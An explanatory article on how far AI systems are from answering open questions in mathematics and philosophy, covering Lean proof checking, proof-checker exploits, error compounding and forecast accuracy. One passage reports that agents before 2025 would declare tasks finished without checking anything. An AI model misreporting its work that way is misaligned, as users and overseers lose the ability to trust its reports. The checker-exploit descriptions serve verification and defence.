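# How far AI systems are from answering hard technical and philosophical questions, and how the gap is measured

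## What makes a question hard, and what it means to be far from an answer

An open question is one with no accepted answer. Mathematics, the sciences and philosophy have many, and researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can answer any that matter. Some think the systems are still far off, others think they are close or already there, and a third group thinks they are close only where someone can check the answer. The evidence is changing quickly. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, which he had found with Claude, a model made by Anthropic. But some of the disagreement is about words, since "hard" and "far" each have several meanings.

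### The systems

These systems are built around a language model, a large network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers run text and code, often trillions of words, through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. In posttraining, they adjust the weights further using example conversations and people's rankings of the model's replies, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing text.

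A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working at length before it answers. Much of that training uses tasks where a program can check the result, for example by testing whether code runs or whether a number matches the known answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. A test result therefore describes a model together with its harness, and the same model may do much better or worse in a different harness.

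### Exam questions and open questions

A graduate chemistry exam question can be so hard that few people could answer it without years of study, but its writer has the answer, and examiners can mark responses by comparing them with it. An open question has no known answer to compare against. Nobody can say beforehand how long the answer will be, or whether current methods could reach it.

The difference affects how to interpret test scores. If a question has a known answer, the model's training data may contain it, a problem known as contamination. Millière and Buckner list contamination among the ways a model can be right for the wrong reasons. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question nobody has answered, although it may well have learned most of the ideas the answer needs.

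An open question isn't necessarily harder than a settled one. Some questions stay open because generations of specialists have failed to answer them, and others because few people have tried. Work on a question that has already been answered can also be very laborious. Fermat's Last Theorem was open from about 1637 until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that in September 2026 dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of computer-checkable code. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who had been leading a human effort to do the same, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

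### Four ways to check an answer

Open questions differ a good deal in what anyone can do with a proposed answer.

The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. If a proposed proof is written in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof checker can test it, whether it came from a person, a machine or a lucky guess. Sometimes ordinary computation is enough to check an answer. Finding two factors of a 500-digit number may be hopeless, but multiplying two proposed factors takes an instant.

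Laboratory experiments and studies of exposed people can show whether a given chemical causes cancer, but they take years, cost a lot and sometimes give misleading results. A question is *checkable* if a proof checker, a computation or an experiment can reliably test its answer.

Nobody can rerun the collapse of the eastern Mediterranean's palace states around 1200 BC, but historians and archaeologists agree that an explanation has to fit the dates, the ruins and the surviving texts, and specialists can reject those that don't. This check relies on expert judgement, which is slower and less reliable than a program. Much of mathematics also relies on expert judgement, because referees read most proofs in ordinary prose. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and that only around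 45% came with any machine-checkable code. OpenAI's authors have since had to retract three of the papers without such code over a sign error. The available check therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the question.

That leaves questions with no agreed method at all, such as whether humans have free will. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call these *conceptual questions* and define them, roughly, by two properties:

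1. We have no realistically accessible correct answer to compare against, and no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
2. We can nevertheless make progress by considering and debating arguments.

Both parts are needed. The first excludes the Riemann hypothesis and the carcinogen. The second excludes questions like how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning of his death, where the answer is out of reach and arguing doesn't help. The boundary with expert judgement is a matter of degree because an answer can be more or less "widely accepted", and a single topic can include questions on both sides. Cooper and colleagues give the example of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself is a mathematical question, but which requirements the rule ought to meet is a conceptual one.

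Cooper and colleagues propose measuring a machine's progress on conceptual questions by grading its arguments rather than its conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and Bob objects that the theory struggles when the amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this is a sensible objection, and that it loses nearly all its force if Alice first said she was considering only finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that this approach is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence for it is that few high-level philosophical debates have ever ended, while both sides often agree on which arguments matter. That seems right, but a machine could score highly for its arguments and still leave us not knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

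### What a Lean check guarantees

Proof checkers are the strongest of the four checks, and mathematicians usually use Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Lean appeals to him mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

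A Lean user writes a statement, in a notation that leaves nothing implicit, and then a proof. Lean expands the proof into a long expression in its own logic, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of that expression against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts it, the statement is guaranteed to follow from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (starting assumptions) in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes this guarantee from the question of what the theorem statement means, which Lean can't settle.

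Xena shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Here is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a, b, c, n$ with $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This error would do little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and somebody would eventually notice. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead.

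Reading the statement is quick when Mathlib already has the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared. In other areas, reading the statement can be a substantial project. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of 12 November 2026, the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

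Anyone checking a Lean proof must also look for extra assumptions. Lean lets users type "sorry" in place of a missing step or declare a new axiom. The editor's blue check marks appear beside a finished theorem even when an earlier result it relies on contains a "sorry". One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a proof's list of axioms is worth printing. The security firm found a text-handling function for which Lean's logical definition gave one result and the compiled program another. Together, these results implied that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem and received blue check marks. The list of axioms revealed the problem because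 it contained a fourth entry, which recorded that the proof relied on compiled code.

The manual recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from an untrusted author, a category that includes all unreviewed AI output. A person writes the intended statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

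Even this assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and it has had some. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes of 28 July, describes a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, with comparator running. The usual defence is to also check the proof with kernels written by other people in other programming languages, since two such programs are unlikely to share a mistake. But the researcher who found the July flaw also showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in a second checker. Two newer checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relied on both, along with several others. When that many independent checkers agree, an error in the logic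 is very unlikely, and it is more likely that someone has misread the statement.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether anyone understands it. According to International Business Times, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians therefore have an answer to whether the hypothesis holds, but not yet to why.

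### Three senses of "far"

People who say that AI systems are far from answering open questions may mean that the systems rarely succeed. They may mean that success takes too much time, money or human help. Or they may mean that the systems lack some necessary ability, so that more effort with the same system would not produce an answer.

A success rate alone doesn't tell us which of these applies. Suppose a system solves 10 problems out of 100. It might have a one-in-ten chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same ten and never the rest. If a system has probability $p$ of success on each try, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

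$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and 30 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. After 30 rounds, the first system would have solved about 96 of the problems and the second would still have solved ten. More attempts can make up for the first system's low success rate, but the second may lack something it needs to solve the rest.

The resources used to reach an answer need the same care, because they include time, computing power and human help. The Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, while Buzzard holds a five-year grant for the task. Yet when Buzzard tried to compile the result, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Human help is the easiest of these resources to overlook. A system that needs a specialist to choose the approach and spot dead ends is further from answering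 questions on its own than it appears from its results.

The claim that a system lacks an ability is the strongest of the three and the hardest to establish. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying capacity. A system may have the competence and still fail for an incidental reason, such as a limit on how much it may write. Theory can sometimes do better than testing. Mathematical proofs show that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cannot compute certain things under certain constraints. But changing the architecture or the way the model is run can lift those limits, so anyone who claims that an ability is missing has to say whether it is missing from the bare model or from the model with its tools.

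A system can be far from an answer in one sense and near in another. Suppose a system works on open problems in graph theory whose statements people have already written in Lean. One attempt in fifty succeeds, each attempt costs $40, and Lean rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them. The system is far from an answer if we measure by success rate, because 98% of its attempts fail, but near if we measure by cost, because a new theorem costs $2,000 on average.

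Suppose 10,000 attempts at another group of problems, costing $400,000 in total, have produced no proofs. The ability to solve these problems may be missing, or attempts may succeed so rarely that a proof is expensive. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 10,000 failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 0.03%. At 0.03%, a proof would cost about $133,000 on average.

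Finally, if the system worked on ancient history instead of graph theory, with the same success rate of one in fifty, an expert would need a day to judge each answer. Finding a good answer would then take about fifty days of reading, in addition to the $2,000. If the expert wrongly approved one in fifty of the bad answers, about half of the approved answers would be wrong.

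## The case that current systems are still far

Most people who think AI systems are still far from answering open questions believe the systems lack an ability that more money or more attempts wouldn't supply, but they disagree about which one. Some say the systems can't frame questions, some say they can't keep long work on track or learn from it, and others say they are unreliable.

### Solving and framing

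In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about which polynomial maps are reversible. Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician who helps test AI on research problems, told Mashable that the result "did not cause me to update my priors" (quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*). He said there are a lot of polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can. A proof shows why something is true, but in his view this counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" (also quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*).

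Blumberg was judging a single result. The general argument behind comments like his goes roughly as follows:

1. In the celebrated cases, people posed the question and fixed what would count as an answer.
2. The systems then found the answer by searching a large space or by combining ideas that already existed.
3. Choosing a worthwhile question and building new theory are different abilities, and solving a posed problem is weak evidence of either.
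4. So the systems may still be far from answering questions that need a new framework, however many posed problems they solve.

The clearest defence of the second premise is *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author. They sort AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Their example of a new application is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, which used ideas from algebraic number theory. They think an expert in that field would probably have found the disproof by looking for a counterexample, but no such expert had a reason to look. None of the results needed an extensive new theory. They expect AI to build such theories eventually, and guess that it will be "sooner rather than later".

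Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, written after Alpöge's November announcement, defends the third premise. It argues that an AI system could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, nearly all of them correct but pointless, and somebody would still need the judgement to pick out the one that matters.

The best reply starts from the Riemann hypothesis. When Schneier and his co-author wrote, Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof came about three months later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had said in March that the problem needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between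 two unconnected areas. Schneier and his co-author already grant that AI is good at finding connections. If Tao was right, a system that can't build theories might still solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and the second premise would matter much less than it seems.

We don't yet know which of Tao's two routes the proof took. Alpöge credits "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" in a note that thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces at length. But two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge can't settle the matter himself because he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He concedes in a footnote that his summary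 of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported.

Alpöge did much of the framing by choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler setting that he understood. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. But Claude did more than fill in details. The argument applies a chain of transformations to a sum of length $X$, and Claude proposed that the chain should have length $\sqrt{X}$, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. For the Jacobian counterexample, an OpenAI researcher said that one of the company's internal models had found essentially the same map on its own, so human guidance may not have been necessary there.

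The first premise is true, but it's also true of most human mathematicians. Andrew Wiles, for example, didn't pose Fermat's Last Theorem. Models can pose questions too, and The Next Web reported that one had already proposed a replacement for the Jacobian conjecture. But proposing a conjecture is easy, and its value may take years to emerge, so the third premise is still untested. That premise matters most for conceptual questions, where deciding what would count as an answer is often most of the work.

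### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put another argument into a formula in talks he gave in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and that these errors are independent. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

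$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, this gives 37% for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 0.005% for $n = 10{,}000$. LeCun concluded that models of this kind would always fail on long answers unless someone redesigned them.

The same formula can support a more optimistic conclusion. If $e$ falls to 0.0001, success over 1,000 steps rises to 90%. The length at which the system succeeds half the time is about $0.69/e$, so making errors ten times rarer makes that length ten times greater, from about 690 steps to about 6,900. A small improvement that would hardly show on a short test can therefore greatly improve performance on long tasks.

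The assumption that errors are permanent fails whenever the system can check its work. The Riemann proof had 17 million lines. If we treat each line as a step in LeCun's formula, Claude would have needed an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing it correctly. It didn't need to be nearly that accurate, because a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and discard those that Lean rejects.

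To see how much this helps, suppose a check catches a fraction $c$ of the bad steps, never rejects a good one, and the system retries each step until something passes. The error rate among accepted steps is then

$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}.$$

A model that gets one step in ten wrong has essentially no chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly without a check. A check that catches 99.9% of errors reduces the remaining error rate per step, $e'$, to about 0.00011 and raises the chance of success to 89%. If the check catches only half the errors, $e'$ is about 0.053 and the chance is again essentially zero. Compounding errors therefore remain a serious problem for long arguments in subjects where the available check is poor.

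The independence assumption can fail too. Suppose the model has a misconception that makes 1% of its steps wrong on one task in ten, and it makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it completes about 90% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 37%. Retrying may not fix the remaining tenth, and a model reviewing its own work may well have the same misconception.

People who build agents have run into this problem. A columnist who builds them for companies wrote in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way. It would declare a task finished without checking anything, or forget the middle of a long job. Builders dealt with this partly by writing rules into the harness, the software around the model. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, Marcus took the industry's use of such software as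 vindication of his view that neural networks aren't enough by themselves. The column includes an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple agent loop. That percentage counts lines of code, so it doesn't measure how much of the success comes from the harness. If a harness does fix the errors, LeCun's argument applies to the bare model and not to the agents people use.

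### Systems that don't learn from their work

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job as well as a person, was about a decade away. He thought models still lacked several abilities, including using computers well, working with inputs other than text, and continual learning, which is the most relevant here. Developers fix a model's weights when training ends, so what a user tells it in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless other software stores it. Karpathy also thought reinforcement learning taught models crudely, because rewarding a right final answer reinforces every step that led to it, including the mistaken ones.

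One argument that current systems are still far from answering hard questions is that such questions take months or years, that people make progress by getting better at the problem as they work, and that a model with fixed weights can't do this. The weakness was easy to see in July 2026. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, described asking Claude what mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one, although it had helped find it a couple of days earlier. When another user showed the proof to Fable 5, the version of Claude involved, it replied that the work came from the same model family in a conversation it didn't remember.

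A harness can supply some of what is missing. It can search the web, keep notes and put them back into the model's input. A Lean file preserves every lemma the system has proved. Claude can also improve earlier work when someone provides it. thezvi's *AI #196* reported that within a week of the Riemann announcement, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

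Still, keeping notes doesn't make a model better at the next problem, as a year of work usually does for a mathematician, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. It's hard to say how much this held back the work on the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge worked with Claude for months and may have carried the lessons from one conversation to the next himself. The result does show that continual learning isn't necessary for every famous problem, at least when an expert is involved throughout. Karpathy's forecast predates all of these results.

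### Uneven and unreliable performance

The last argument is that people can't infer general ability from a brilliant result, because AI systems that succeed at very hard tasks still fail at much easier ones. If success in mathematics doesn't predict success in biology or history, the mathematical results are weak evidence of how close the systems are to answering open questions in other fields.

Since 2025, Marcus has objected to measures that count a task as within a system's reach if the system succeeds half the time. By LeCun's formula, if a system makes errors at a constant rate and completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it completes 90% of tasks only up to about an hour and a half long, and 99% only up to about nine minutes. The objection is a good one against letting such a system run a payroll, but it is much weaker for open mathematics, where Lean can reject the failures with little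 effort.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February, catalogue many kinds of failure. They separate fundamental failures, which come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks, from limitations in particular areas. A third category covers robustness problems, where a model answers correctly and then fails after a minor change in the question. Some of their examples are:

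- Earlier information interferes with later updates much more than it does in people, so a model may return an old figure after the text has revised it.
- Changing the order of the information, or putting an irrelevant number first, can change the answer.
- A model may give contradictory moral judgements when someone rewords the question or asks it in another language.

Some of the failures were already diminishing in the older models the survey covers. GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of tracking another person's beliefs. The 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of those tests but remain brittle when testers change the details. Results on these older models can't establish what late-2026 systems get wrong.

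AI systems' abilities have remained uneven. In November 2026 a forecaster asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later said its biggest mistake was not considering that the question might be a sign that a proof already existed. That month the newsletter thezvi also judged that AI systems were still "remarkably bad" at writing, and its *AI #197* described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Both assessments are one writer's impressions, not results from controlled tests.

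It is harder to tell whether the order effects persist in current models. Song and colleagues trace them partly to the transformer's masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. That cause remains in models that still use this design, although writing out their working may help them compensate. Testers could check by giving current models the same questions in different orders.

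Neither Marcus nor LeCun changed his conclusion after the Riemann proof. In an earlier debate described in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, LeCun argued against language models on the grounds that they need about 30 trillion words of text, while a small child learns intuitive physics within months. He made a similar comparison on 22 November 2026. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his remark that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while cars that can drive themselves anywhere still don't exist despite billions of hours of training data. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's comparison is decent evidence that AI systems learn inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still prove theorems.

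Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a more general reply to the argument from unevenness. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes a post in which he wrote that models had needed domain knowledge, context and know-how to work in other areas, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He may be right, though his company sells AI and has an interest in this view. Even if he is, answering a historian's or biologist's question still requires that knowledge and context, so his explanation doesn't by itself show that an answer is near.

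Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions on most subjects. His point about the tools is stronger, since the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine has nothing equivalent.

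The result counts against what Marcus said earlier. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus also predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction has held up much better. It is also narrower, because it is compatible with AI being close to answering open questions wherever answers can be checked reliably.

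## The case that current systems are close, and how earlier forecasts fared

People who think AI systems are close to answering open questions, or can already answer them, mostly argue from the trend. AI systems have quickly achieved a series of feats that experts called out of reach, and the trend hasn't stopped. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. For these reasons, they expect AI systems to overcome the remaining barriers soon.

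Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which four years earlier could hardly produce one sensible line of a program, were now doing most of the programming at the largest AI companies. In January 2026 he had argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow development and let independent outsiders evaluate the models, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

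Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, based his case on mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and mathematicians had previously solved only one of them. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) quotes Bubeck calling the result "a spectacular culmination of the arc we have seen over the past twelve months". Calling it a culmination was premature, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed ten weeks later.

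### AI that speeds up AI research

If better models speed up AI research, the next models will arrive sooner than a forecast that extends the past trend would predict. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that coding agents seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating" its research. It also said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

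OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, and it noted that its computing power had also grown. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. As agents take over more of the work, the parts they can't do take up a larger share of researchers' time.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a sense of how much those leftover parts matter. If agents make a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

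$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If agents do half of the research work ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.8, and even infinitely fast agents would at most double its speed. If they can do nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the factor is 5.3. The share of research that agents can do therefore matters more than how fast they do it, and counting code or experiments doesn't reveal that share. Any acceleration so far is already part of the trend, so only further acceleration would bring the forecast dates forward.

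AI companies benefit when investors believe these claims. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called stories of imminent AGI "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Calling for a slowdown seems unlikely to help a company raise money, although warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it. The warnings are decent evidence that Amodei and Pachocki believe what they say, but not that they are right.

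### Forecasts of a Millennium problem

Forecasts with dates are a better test. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 250 of them estimated when an AI system could take a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI's model did something very similar less than three years after the survey.

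That is a large miss, but a 50% date isn't a prediction that nothing will happen earlier. Suppose the chance of success were the same every year. A 50% chance within 27 years would then imply a chance within three years of

$$1 - 2^{-3/27} \approx 7\%.$$

An event with a 7% chance is surprising but does happen. The respondents' actual distribution may have given the early years more or less weight than this.

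It's also debatable whether OpenAI met the condition about human input. Metz reports that its researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. A strict judge could say nobody has yet done what the question described. Still, it would be surprising if removing the remaining human help took until 2050.

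Other forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. According to thezvi, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 just before Alpöge released one, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

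Low forecasts were sometimes right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users about the period before July 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance, and no AI system solved one in that time. About a year later, in response to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI. That isn't a bad forecast either, since it allowed for a human solving the problem first.

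A few people predicted the timing almost exactly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. One was solved about 20 months later, though by OpenAI. thezvi also credits a poster called Myk, who wrote in July 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. But Myk also wrote that the proof would fit in a tweet. So many people post predictions about AI that somebody was likely to name the right day, and a correct guess means little unless we also count the wrong ones.

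The wording of a question can even reverse who gets credit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 40%. Hassabis's remark influenced him most, and he suspected he was still underestimating progress.

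Mayland had also read the prize rules, which the question relied on. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. He therefore gave a 2% probability for 2027, and that forecast will almost certainly be scored as accurate, even though OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. The one earlier prize took seven years from publication to acceptance. If this one takes as long, the correct answer to the 2030 question will officially be "no".

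Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. If the answer in 2030 is "yes", Mayland would score 0.36 and the panel about 0.63. If the answer is "no" because of the waiting period, Mayland would score 0.16 and the panel 0.04. The panel would then have the better score, even though Mayland had correctly expected faster progress.

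### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of AGI are harder to score because most of their dates haven't arrived, but shorter-range predictions offer some evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The best horizon was then an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

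Yet the same experts thought AGI was a long way off. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median forecast is a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. News reports tend to leave out the condition. A person who held all of these median beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

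Some of the people who expected AGI soonest have moved their dates later. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described AGI arriving in 2027 and disaster following soon after. According to Marcus, one of its creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, had concluded by November 2025 that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Some forecasters may therefore have been too optimistic about general ability, even though most were too pessimistic about mathematics. That is roughly what we'd expect if progress in mathematics didn't bring equal progress in general ability.

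Definitions account for part of the spread in dates:

| What has to be possible | Whose forecast | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 2034 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2050, if before 2100 |
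| Every occupation is fully automatable | AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 | 2098 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives both AI Impacts dates. The third definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, which is much harder than being intelligent enough for most office jobs, as the first requires, so the third date should be later than the first. The second definition is stricter still, because it includes physical work and requires lower costs, yet its date is eight years earlier than the third. Who answered and how the question was worded must therefore matter too.

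Grace and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts. They gave different questions to random groups from one sample, so the groups should have held similar views. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Some respondents estimated the chance of success by fixed dates, and others estimated when the chance would reach a fixed level. For tasks, the first method put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. With effects this large, a forecast of AGI in 2050 can't rule out 2035 or 2070.

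The 2024 survey also had a 10% response rate and probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, found that most groups responded at similar rates, so low participation may not have distorted that round much. A more serious problem with the 2024 survey is its age. Although AI Impacts published it in September 2026, respondents answered before any of that year's mathematical results.

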